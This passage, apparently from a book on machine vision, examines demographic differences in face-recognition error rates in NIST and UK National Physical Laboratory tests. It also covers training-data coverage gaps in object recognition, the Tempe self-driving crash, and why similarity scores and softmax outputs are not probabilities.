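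NIST's search test shows how the makeup of a gallery can distort comparisons between groups. In one example, NIST reports a false positive identification rate (FPIR) about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. But the gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 East European women. Dividing each group's rate by the number of women in that group reduces the ratio to about 60. The gallery contained 10,675 West African women, and the same correction raises their FPIR ratio to East European women from about 19 to about 50.

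The formula, like the model for a single group, does not fit every product. NIST says that algorithms that hold FPIR steady as the gallery grows also reduce the differences between groups. Most specialists assume that the false match rate for fingerprints and irises does not depend on demographic group, so only the numbers enrolled would matter.

### The Police National Database test

British police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results of an independent test of the database's Cognitec algorithm.

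The laboratory had photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from agencies for actors and extras, with some police cadets. The photographs included custody-style portraits, selfies and pictures from phones and ordinary cameras. The gallery contained about 180,000 images, nearly all real custody photographs. It had about 30,000 images for each sex in each of three ethnic groups (Asian, Black and White), so unequal numbers of images cannot explain the differences between these groups.

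The laboratory ran 3,513 mate-present searches. Without a threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of them and second in two more, and the algorithm could not process the remaining photograph. These searches alone would have shown almost no difference between groups. The laboratory also ran 3,914 mate-absent searches, and the table gives the FPIR for each group at five thresholds.

| Threshold | TPIR, everyone | FPIR, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black men | Black women |
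|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 6.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 26.8% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, Black women had a much higher FPIR than Black men, so race alone does not account for the pattern. Sex alone does not account for it either, since Asian men had a higher FPIR than Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), although that difference could easily be chance. The training data might contain few Black women in particular, but the test could not establish this.

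The FPIR also differed by age, at 5.2% for subjects aged 21 to 29 and 0.1% for those over 41. The published rates do not separate age from ethnicity, so if the Black and Asian volunteers were younger than the White ones, age could explain some of the ethnic gap.

An algorithm can have a high FPIR for a group at a fixed threshold because it gives that group higher scores throughout, even if it separates the group's faces well. This seems to have happened with the Asian subjects. At a threshold of 0.85, their FPIR was 0.2% and their TPIR 99.2%, about as good as the White subjects' 0.04% and 98.7% at 0.80. A stricter threshold for Asian faces would therefore have removed most of the gap.

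The same adjustment works less well for Black subjects, whose FPIR at 0.85 was still 0.6% while their TPIR had fallen to 96.8%. The algorithm separated their faces less well. Skewed training data would have this effect, but poorly lit photographs could too.

A system usually applies one threshold to everyone because it cannot adjust it to the person in the probe. NIST advises owners to set the threshold for the group with the highest FPIR. For the Cognitec algorithm, a threshold of 0.90 removed every false positive in the test but missed 13.1% of mates for Black subjects, 8.7% for White subjects and 2.1% for Asian subjects.

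The National Physical Laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top false candidate if police searched for people who were not in the database and whose demographics matched those of people arrested. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would make up 29% of these candidates, compared with about 69% of arrests in the laboratory's figures. Asian men would make up 27% of the candidates and 7% of arrests, and Black women 9% of the candidates and 1% of arrests. As the laboratory notes, the choice of probe images can affect these shares of candidates more than the algorithm does. Even so, Black women's share of the false candidates would be about nine times their share of arrests.

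### What 401 people can establish

The thousands of searches make the test look more precise than it is, because each volunteer supplied about ten mate-absent probes. If a woman has a lookalike in the gallery, several of her photographs are likely to match the same record. Ten searches with her face therefore provide much less information than one search for each of ten different women.

The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from 60 people and has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. If their roughly 590 searches had been independent, the standard error would have been about 1.2 points, so the repeated photographs gave only as much information as about 130 independent searches. A rough 95% interval for the true rate runs from 5% to 15%, which is wide but still far above the rate for Black men.

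The White subjects' rate of 0.04% is even less certain. Its standard error is also 0.04 points, as one would expect if a single person caused all the false positives. The ratio between the two groups' rates, about 140 (5.5% divided by 0.04%), is therefore too uncertain to show that the algorithm is 140 times worse for Black people. At 0.75, where false positives are more common, the ratio is about ten, and at 0.70 it is about four. The laboratory's finding of a statistically significant difference is much more reliable than any one ratio.

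A later test with the same volunteers shows how much one person can affect a group's rate. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers software that compares passers-by with a watchlist. The volunteers each walked past police cameras about ten times. Twenty-seven people caused all 48 false alerts at a threshold of 45, and three people caused all seven at a threshold of 55.

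Only one of the 60 Black women had any false alerts at 55, but the group's average rate was 0.83%, so her own rate must have been about 50%, or five alerts in ten walks. One Asian man and one Black man had the other two of the seven alerts. The laboratory calculates a rate for each person before averaging, so its standard errors allow for this clustering. It found no significant difference between groups at 55.

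A looser threshold of 40 produced enough false alerts to show a pattern. With a watchlist of 180,000 images, the FPIR was 10.2% for Black women, 3.1% for Black men and 0.2% for White women. Corsight's software, like Cognitec's, had its highest rate for Black women. However, the two tests used the same volunteers, so they are not independent evidence about Black women in general.

### The replacement algorithm

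The Home Office has chosen an Idemia algorithm for a new national face-matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeats the Cognitec test with the same volunteers and almost the same gallery. In every mate-present search, the right person came first with a score of at least 3981. The highest score in a mate-absent search was 3051. Any threshold between these scores gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of zero for every group.

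To look for differences, the laboratory had to lower the threshold until errors appeared. At an overall FPIR of 2.0%, the rate was 1.5% for White subjects, 2.4% for both Asian and Black subjects, and 3.8% for Black women. None of these differences was statistically significant. The Cognitec algorithm at 0.80 had a similar overall FPIR of 2.7% but far larger gaps. The faces and photographs were the same for both algorithms, so the improvement must come from the software. Idemia may have used better training data, a different training method or both.

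The perfect result comes from a small group of people. If 5% of Black women had a lookalike in the gallery who scored above the threshold, a sample of 60 would have about a one in twenty chance of including none of these women. The laboratory also left out comparisons between two identical twins, whose photographs scored as highly against each other as two photographs of one person usually do.

The national gallery is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test. A set of 3,914 searches would probably not detect an FPIR of 0.01%, but if the Idemia algorithm follows the binomial model, that rate would grow to about 1% with 19 million records. The test photographs were generally good, with faces in focus and about 200 pixels between the eyes. Images from security cameras may bring the scores of mates and strangers closer together.

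A similar objection came up in Parliament over the laboratory's earlier test of a police face recognition system. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, called the results "a snapshot of a single version of a single system". The Home Office seems to accept that one test is not enough. Its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia results says that the department will also use other evidence to recommend settings and will monitor the service's accuracy and fairness in use.

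Those settings could bring back group differences even without any false matches. When the National Physical Laboratory raised the threshold to 7727, well above the range with perfect results, the TPIR fell to 95.3% for Black men and 90.2% for Black women. At that threshold, the system missed Black women about twice as often as Black men.

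## Skewed training data and misnamed objects

Object recognition systems also make more errors on things that their training data covers poorly. Three gaps can lead a system to misname an object. The right name may be missing from the label list, as when a classifier for dogs, cats and horses receives a photo of a fox. The name may be on the list, but the training set may contain very few examples of the object. Or the training set may contain many examples, but only in certain settings, as when every cow stands on grass.

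Depending on the gap, a developer needs to add the missing name, collect more pictures of the rare object, or photograph the common object in new places. More photos of common objects in their usual settings, such as cows in pastures, would not fix any of these gaps.

### Common objects in unfamiliar settings

A network learns to use anything in its training images that helps it tell the classes apart, including the background. If cows nearly always appear on grass, grass is good evidence for "cow", and training rewards the network for using it. In an example from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), the commercial service Clarifai labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

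A few photos are weak evidence, so the researchers also ran a controlled test with camera traps, fixed cameras that an animal triggers by its movement or body heat. They trained a network on images from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken on other days at those sites and on images from nine new sites. The error rate was 19% at the original sites and 41% at the new ones, even though the new sites had the same kinds of animal in similar proportions.

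A fixed camera makes the background an unusually good clue to the species. Each site had its own mix of animals, so if one camera mostly recorded coyotes, the network could have learned to link that camera's rocks and bushes with coyotes. When the researchers cropped the images to the animal, removing most of the background, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones, which was still more than twice as high. Lighting, distance and camera angle also vary between sites and could explain some of the remaining difference.

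Moving a camera-trap classifier to another region adds unfamiliar species as well as unfamiliar backgrounds. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, warned that accuracy can then collapse. They proposed finding the animals with a general detector and training a classifier for each new region on a small set of local images. *WildIng* (2026) presents a wildlife model designed to work across regions and tests it on images from the African savanna and the American Southwest.

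### Differences between countries and incomes

ImageNet and Open Images, two of the best-known image collections of the 2010s, came largely from rich countries. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) traced the origin of as many of the photos as they could. In their samples, about 45% of ImageNet and 32% of Open Images came from the United States, while China and India together supplied about 3% of each.

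The researchers also asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A classifier trained on ImageNet tended to label these pictures "chain mail", a kind of armour. When the researchers mapped which parts of the images had most influenced the classifier, the maps highlighted the men's faces, although the obvious explanation for the label is that the clothes resembled metal mesh. The skewed training set probably contributed to the error, but the maps don't show how.

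*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six systems, including services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on photos of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the object. Accuracy was about 10% lower for homes with incomes under $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 percentage points lower for items from Somalia or Burkina Faso than for items from the United States.

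Some objects looked different. All six systems labelled a photo of soap from Nepal as food, with suggestions including cheese, bread and cake. Other objects were in unexpected places, such as toothbrushes in homes without a bathroom. Language can also skew a training set, because developers usually collected images by searching the web for English words. When DeVries and colleagues searched for the same nouns in English and Hindi, they got visibly different pictures.

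Part of the gap may come from the test's labels. The photographers sometimes named an object by its use, so a "refrigerator" in a poor household could be a pot for keeping things cool. A system that answered "pot" would be marked wrong, even though most people would call the object a pot.

The visual differences also vary by object. *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023) compares photos from low-income and high-income homes. Background was among the main differences for kitchen sinks and toilet paper, while nappies differed mostly in colour, shape and texture. More varied backgrounds alone would therefore not close the gap.

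DeVries and colleagues tested products from February 2019, so their accuracy figures are out of date. Current services may do much better, but measuring any improvement would require a new test.

### Rare objects and web-scale training

The version of ImageNet that many developers used had about 1.2 million images. Newer systems train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which lets them name objects that nobody chose in advance as training classes.

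Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, tested this expectation by counting how often 4,029 concepts appeared in the training data. They counted a picture only if its caption named the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the picture. They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. The CLIP models' accuracy on a concept rose roughly in line with the logarithm of its count:

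accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log₁₀(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples of the concept, *a* is a constant, and *b* is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in *n*. Suppose *b* is 10 percentage points and a model is 40% accurate on a concept with 100 examples. It would need 1,000 examples to reach 50% and 10,000 to reach 60%.

If the formula holds, collecting more of the web may not close the gap between common and rare concepts. With the same *b*, accuracy is 30 points higher for a concept with 100,000 examples than for one with 100. A crawl ten times larger might contain ten times as many examples of both, which would raise each by 10 points and leave the gap unchanged. The gap narrows only when accuracy on the common concept approaches 100% and has little room left to rise. Collecting pictures of only the rare concept would narrow the gap with far fewer new images.

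A different web crawl would probably not help much. More than two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets, and concepts that were rare in one dataset tended to be rare in the others. In 5% to 36% of the image-caption pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and the image also had no concept in common, so those pairs are of limited use.

Udandarao and colleagues also built a test called Let It Wag! from 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. But the gap narrowed among larger models, where each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet went with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts. This is good evidence that scale helps.

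The link between frequency and accuracy is a correlation, and rare things may also be harder to recognise. A wormsnake looks much like other small snakes, even if a training set contains many pictures of it. The researchers found the same trend in models trained on 30 million artificial images with a different mix of concepts, so difficulty alone is less likely to explain the result. They also found it after removing the 50 million training images that most resembled the test images. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results do not establish how large the gap is in 2026 systems.

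### When the right name is not on the list

To classify pictures with a model like CLIP, the user writes a list of possible names. The model converts each name into an embedding and returns the name whose embedding is most similar to that of the picture. The list therefore works like a gallery. The user can add a name without retraining the model, which is an advantage over older classifiers. But if the right name is missing, the model returns the closest name on the list.

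Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, argue that this makes the models closed-set in use, even if their training data included the object. They tested six models on 50,000 ImageNet photos, each with one of 1,000 labels. Each model classified every photo twice, once with the full list of labels and once without the correct one, so every answer in the second run was wrong. They then checked whether these wrong answers had lower scores than the correct answers from the first run, in which case a threshold could remove them.

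The scores separated right from wrong answers poorly. With the full list, CLIP named 31,023 photos correctly. A threshold low enough to keep 95% of those answers would also keep about 34,000 of the 50,000 wrong ones. For LanguageBind, the most accurate of the six models, a threshold that kept 95% of its correct answers would also keep about 27,000 wrong ones. A threshold strict enough to make 95% of the accepted answers correct would keep only 11% of LanguageBind's correct answers and 3% of CLIP's.

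The share of accepted answers that are correct depends on the test's design, in which the right label was missing half the time. If a user's list lacks the right name for only one picture in a hundred, most of the wrong answers accepted will be cases where the right name was on the list but the model chose another. Users seldom know how often the right name is missing, just as investigators seldom know how often a gallery contains the person they are searching for.

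Listing every noun in the language would probably not solve the problem. Miller and colleagues lengthened the list of labels with related names from WordNet, a large database of English words. The longer the list, the more often the models misnamed objects whose correct labels were on it, and the worse the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. The extra names give a model more similar labels to confuse with the correct one, just as a larger biometric gallery contains more lookalikes.

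The researchers also tested seven object detectors, which locate objects as well as name them. When the list left out every object known to be in a picture, the detectors still reported an average of about 20 to 300 objects per picture. Many of these detections had low scores, but with a threshold that kept 95% of the correct detections, at least 78% of the accepted detections were still wrong.

Better models may reduce the problem. The more accurate of the six classifiers were generally better at separating right from wrong answers, but there was no such clear pattern among the detectors. These results do not apply directly to chatbots that describe a picture in their own words, because they do not need a list, but these chatbots can still misname objects.

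### Measuring coverage

Counting the images in each class can reveal rare classes, but it can't reveal that a common class appears only in certain settings. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, therefore define coverage for combinations of attributes. A pattern specifies values for some attributes and leaves the others open. "Cow, on a beach, at any time of day" is one example. The coverage of a pattern *P* in a dataset *D* is the number of records that match it:

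cov(*P*, *D*) = |{*t* ∈ *D* : *t* matches *P*}|

The pattern is uncovered if cov(*P*, *D*) < *τ*, where *τ* is a minimum the user chooses. Asudeh and colleagues suggest about 30 as a rule of thumb.

The table shows an invented training set of 10,000 photos with three attributes, namely animal, setting and light.

| Animal and setting | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Cow in a pasture | 3,000 | 1,000 |
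| Cow on a beach | 400 | 4 |
| Horse in a pasture | 2,500 | 900 |
| Horse on a beach | 1,500 | 696 |

Each value is common on its own. The set has 4,404 photos of cows, 2,600 of beaches and 2,600 taken at night. Every pair of values is also well covered, including 404 photos of cows on beaches. But only four photos show a cow on a beach at night, so with a threshold of 30 photos, that combination is uncovered.

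Overall accuracy hides the gap because it weights each combination by its share of the test photos:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of combination *g*) × (accuracy on *g*)

Suppose a classifier misidentifies every cow on a beach at night but gets 95% of all other photos right. If the test photos have the same mix as the training set, its overall accuracy is 94.96%. Checking one attribute at a time barely reveals this failure, because accuracy is still 94.9% both for cows and for night photos. But at a coastal farm where a fifth of the photos show cows on the beach at night, accuracy would fall to 76%.

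An experiment by Asudeh and colleagues shows the same effect with real data, though not with images. They used 6,889 criminal records to train a simple model to predict which people had reoffended. The data included 100 Hispanic women, and the researchers set aside 20 of them as a test group. When the training data included none of the other 80, the model was right for fewer than half of the test group. Its accuracy for that group improved as they added the 80 women, but its overall accuracy stayed at 76%. The exact figures for the test group are very uncertain because it had only 20 people.

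Poor coverage can harm some groups more than others. When the researchers removed women classified as "other races" from the training data, accuracy for that group was 39%. When they removed men in the same category, it was 59%. The researchers suggest that the men's records were more like the rest of the data, so what the model learned from other people applied better to them.

The definition also depends on someone choosing and recording the right attributes. A camera-trap dataset that records species and date but not background cannot show that coyotes appear in front of only three hillsides. Recording everything soon becomes impractical. An attribute with *c* possible values multiplies the number of patterns by *c* + 1, because a pattern can also leave the attribute unspecified. Three attributes with two values each produce 27 patterns, and 20 such attributes produce about 3.5 billion.

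### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes how the software classified her in the seconds before the crash.

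The car detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the label to predict where the object would go. It expected a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane to follow the lane, and treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever a label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

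| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
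| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software detected Herzberg in good time but never labelled her a pedestrian. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it consistently labelled a pedestrian.

The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. It had been about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation, it could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's normal braking limits if the software had predicted that she would keep walking.

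The label "other" let the software register an unknown object, as an open-set system should, but the software then treated the object as if it would stay still. Rejecting an unfamiliar input is useful only if the system then responds safely.

The NTSB did not establish whether the training data lacked images of people pushing bicycles, so the crash is not a proven case of a training gap. The agency's clearest evidence concerns the expectations developers built into the software. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally encountered pedestrians crossing between junctions, a hazard the company had trained them for.

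The NTSB named the car operator's inattention, not the software, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity if she had been watching the road. The NTSB also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak state oversight as contributing factors.

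Uber later revised the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changed. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the revised system would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Uber's estimate covers several changes at once, so it does not show how much a correct label alone would have helped.

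## Why a wrong answer can carry a high score

A classifier with no "fox" on its list can label a fox "dog" with a share of 84%, and Ben's record can score 0.56 against a photo of Carl. Neither number is the probability that the answer is right, though people often call both "confidence". They also use that word for calibrated probabilities and likelihood ratios, which come closer to what a detective or a judge needs.

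| Quantity | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | How alike two records are to one algorithm | Two face photos score 0.56 |
| Softmax share | How far one class's logit exceeds the others on the list | "Dog" gets 84% |
| Calibrated probability | How often answers with this number are right | Of 1,000 answers given at 84%, about 840 are correct |
| Likelihood ratio | How much more common a result is when two pictures show the same person than when they don't | A score is 20 times as common for the same person |

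As a formula, the likelihood ratio is:

likelihood ratio = P(score | same person) / P(score | different people)

A ratio of 1 means the score is no evidence either way. The probability of a match also depends on how likely a match was before the comparison, so even a high ratio does not give that probability on its own.

Researchers sometimes conflate these quantities too. Deng, Xiong and colleagues (2021) write in *Harnessing Unrecognizable Faces for Improving Face Recognition* that cosine similarity is the usual estimate of the probability that two photos show the same person. But cosine similarity can be negative, unlike a probability, and a similarity of 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance. In one set of tests in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching More Accurately* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026), only about 0.2% of searches using sharp photographs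 of people who were not in the gallery reached even 0.495.

### What "93% match" means

Suppose a police printout shows a "93% match". Florida police have cited percentages like this when making arrests. The number is probably a similarity score the vendor has rescaled to run from 0 to 100. One simple way to do this is to add 1 to the cosine similarity and halve the result, so that a cosine of 0.86 becomes 93%. On that scale, two embeddings at right angles, with a cosine of 0, would be a "50% match".

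Without more information, the 93% on the printout means only that this algorithm found the two pictures more alike than a pair it would score at 92%. It does not mean that there is a 93% chance the pictures show the same person, that 93% of their facial features agree, or that only 7% of such matches are wrong.

The vendor would have to publish test results that let others calculate a likelihood ratio before the printout could serve as evidence. Suppose that, with sharp probes, 2% of mate-present searches give the mate a score of about 93%, and 0.1% of mate-absent searches give the top stranger such a score. The likelihood ratio is then 20. With blurred probes, perhaps only 0.2% of mates score that high, against the same 0.1% of strangers, so the ratio falls to 2 even though the printout would still read "93% match".

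The tests would therefore have to resemble the case, with the same version of the software, images of similar quality, and people of similar age, sex and ethnicity. The gallery should also be of similar size, because a wrong top candidate is the highest-scoring of thousands or millions of strangers. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) found that the best stranger's score in a search was typically higher than the score of a random pair of strangers. According to the literature review in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), larger galleries raise the best stranger's score further, while scores for true matches stay much the same. A likelihood ratio based on random pairs would therefore exaggerate the strength of the evidence from a search.

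The size of the test also limits the claim. If none of 10,000 independent mate-absent searches reaches 93%, the true rate of such scores could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000.

### How softmax exaggerates

Softmax can turn a modest lead into near-certainty. If a classifier with two classes produces logits of 2 and 1, the first class scores 73%. Tripling the logits to 6 and 3 raises its score to 95%, and multiplying the original logits by ten, to 20 and 10, raises it above 99.99%. Scaling the logits this way doesn't change the order of the classes or add any evidence about the photo.

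Training encourages large logits. For each training image, developers usually penalise the network by the negative logarithm of the share it gives the correct class. If the first class is correct, the penalty is 0.31 at the original logits, 0.05 when they are three times as large and 0.00005 when they are ten times as large. Even after the network ranks the correct class first for every training image, further training can therefore lower the penalty by enlarging the logits. The network then tends to produce large logits for unfamiliar objects too.

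*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that this overconfidence can approach 100% in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a straight-line function of the input.

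Now take an input *x* and multiply all its numbers by a growing factor *α*. The input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where the logit of class *k* is:

*z*ₖ(*αx*) = *α* *s*ₖ + *c*ₖ

Here *s*ₖ and *c*ₖ are constants for that direction and region. If one class has the largest slope *s*ₖ, its lead over the others grows linearly with *α*, and softmax pushes its share towards 100% even as the input moves further from the training data.

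The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical slopes for every input feature within a region. It also assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixels cannot be brighter than pure white, so the theorem does not prove that a photo of a fox will get a share near 100%. It also does not cover networks with components that are not piecewise linear, such as the layer normalisation in many recent image models. But it means that developers cannot count on an ordinary ReLU classifier to become less confident as its inputs become stranger.

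Face matching with cosine similarity avoids this problem. Multiplying an embedding by ten makes it longer but doesn't change its angle to other embeddings, so the score stays the same.

### Why calibration does not carry over

A classifier is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence *p*, a share *p* of the answers it gives at that confidence is correct. To measure how far it falls short, testers usually sort its answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

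calibration error = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n* is the total number of answers, *n*_b is the number in band *b*, and the other two terms are the band's share of correct answers and its average confidence.

The table shows a hypothetical classifier that is perfectly calibrated on 1,000 photos of animals on its list. A user then adds 250 photos of foxes, which are not on the list. The classifier misnames all of them, 150 at 95% confidence and 100 at 60%.

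| Stated confidence | Correct, familiar photos only | Correct, with foxes added |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 760 of 800 (95%) | 760 of 950 (80%) |
| 60% | 120 of 200 (60%) | 120 of 300 (40%) |
| Calibration error | 0 points | 16.2 points |

Calibrating the classifier on more familiar photos would not help. Temperature scaling, a standard method, divides all the logits by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of test photos. This can correct the inflated confidence that training causes. But the dog and the fox in the earlier example had the same gaps between their logits, so they would still get identical shares whatever number was chosen.

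Another weakness of a calibrated match probability is that it depends on the share of searches that have a mate. If a vendor calibrates on searches where half have a mate, its percentages will be too high for a police force whose searches rarely have one. A likelihood ratio doesn't depend on that share, so it transfers better between users, but it still depends on image quality.

Pangelinan and colleagues measured how much image quality affects match scores in ten versions of AdaFace, an academic algorithm designed to cope with poor images. They set a threshold of 0.495 using sharp mugshots of Black men, then searched for 2,123 men in galleries of up to 12,926. When the gallery contained another photo of the man, at least 98.9% of searches with sharp images scored above the threshold. After the researchers shrank the search images to 14 × 14 pixels and enlarged them again, fewer than 2% of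 these searches did.

The researchers also worked out the best threshold for each combination of gallery and image quality, using the correct answers, which a police force would not have. These thresholds ranged from 0.296 to 0.519. With 12,500 men enrolled, the best threshold was 0.495 for sharp probes and 0.322 for the poorest ones. A top score of 0.40 would therefore suggest a stranger if the probe was sharp and a mate if it was very blurred. The evidence covers thresholds in academic networks, not the calibrated probabilities of commercial products, but any probability calculated from the score alone would have the same problem.

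### A poor probe against good records

King (2023), a face recognition researcher, searched for his own face in MORPH, a gallery of mugshots that did not include him. The ten best candidates scored between 0.33 and 0.37, below the 0.7 above which he considers a match likely. Such low scores are easy to dismiss when the probe photo is good, but when it is poor, the right person may score no higher.

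Bhatta and colleagues used MORPH images and three academic algorithms to test what happens to match scores when the gallery images stay sharp but the probes get gradually worse. Strangers' scores hardly changed, but the scores of mates, which are images of the same person, fell until some lookalikes scored higher. With one algorithm, ArcFace, a stranger outscored the mate in more than 1% of searches for women at the strongest blur. When they shrank the probes from 224 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28, this happened in more than 10% of searches for women.

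The paper calls these shares false positive identification rates, but unlike NIST's FPIR, they come from searches with a mate in the gallery. The tests also used faces the researchers had already located and aligned. A real system might fail to find such a small face and return nothing, unless an operator marked it by hand.

Sunglasses have a similar effect even when the picture looks sharp to a person. In *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) digitally added sunglasses to photographs of 575 White women and 575 White men. They chose levels of blur and low resolution that reduced mates' scores by about as much as sunglasses did, then combined them. The table gives the number of people for whom AdaFace gave a stranger a higher score than the mate.

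| Change to the probe | Women (of 575) | Men (of 575) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses | 3 (0.5%) | 0 |
| Blur | 1 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Low resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Sunglasses and blur | 26 (4.5%) | 9 (1.6%) |
| Sunglasses and low resolution | 19 (3.3%) | 5 (0.9%) |

Blur and sunglasses together caused 26 errors among the women, but only four when applied separately. Each flaw alone reduced the mate's score lead over the highest-scoring stranger by about 0.19, and the combination reduced it by about 0.37, close to the sum. Most mates had a large enough lead to stay ahead after one such loss, but more of them fell behind after two. Testing one flaw at a time can therefore make a system look much safer than it is with real camera footage, which often has several flaws. The gallery was small, so errors would probably be more common in a larger police database.

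Part of the sunglasses problem comes from a gap in the training data. Only about 3.8% of the images in WebFace4M, a widely used training set, showed dark sunglasses, according to the researchers' automatic detector. They trained new networks on a smaller set and raised the share of such images from zero to 23%. Errors on women wearing sunglasses fell by 43%, or by 57% when the added images were computer-generated, and errors on men disappeared. More training can teach a network to rely on the rest of the face, though it cannot restore the features that sunglasses hide.

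A threshold changes which errors a poor probe causes. Cuellar (2025) degraded computer-generated faces in five ways, including blur, low resolution and changes of pose. False positives were most common near the original image quality, while misses increased as the images got worse. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern, because degraded probes get low scores and the threshold rejects them whether or not the match is correct. But an investigator who searches without a threshold may have learned that good leads from security cameras often have modest scores, so a lookalike with the same score will seem just as convincing.

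### When both images are poor

The similarity score between two strangers can also rise when both images are poor. *Recognizability Embedding Enhancement for Very Low Resolution Face Recognition and Quality* (Chai, 2023) treats matching two very low-resolution faces as a separate problem from matching one such face to a good gallery image.

Deng and colleagues found that the embeddings of faces too blurred to recognise gathered in one place, away from those of all the recognisable faces. They had expected each blurred face to drift towards the boundary between its own identity and its neighbours', which would have kept degraded pictures of very different people far apart.

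The researchers checked this on 10,000 face images by spoiling a tenth of them with blur, low resolution, rotation or obstructions. When software grouped the embeddings by similarity, the spoiled images formed a cluster more than a hundred times larger than any other. The same kind of cluster appeared in unaltered photographs. It mixed blurred, dark and partly hidden faces, so they were not grouped simply because they looked alike.

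Poor images can cause both missed matches and false matches. Blurring a photo of Carl makes it less similar to his sharp photo, so the system may fail to recognise him. Blurring also makes the photo more similar to a blurred photo of Ben, so the two may score as a strong match. The score is high because neither image contains enough detail to identify anyone.

To test how much these comparisons mattered, the researchers measured each image's distance from the centre of the cluster:

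*e* = 1 − cos(*f*, *u*)

Here *f* is the image's embedding and *u* is the average embedding of unrecognisable faces. They treated any pair as a non-match if either image's *e* was below a set limit. On one standard test, this reduced the error rate by 58% at a false match rate of one in 100,000.

Shops are more exposed to this problem than police forces that search good mugshots. The clustering of poor images could explain why one Rite Aid record produced more than 900 alerts in five days, though nobody appears to have tested this.

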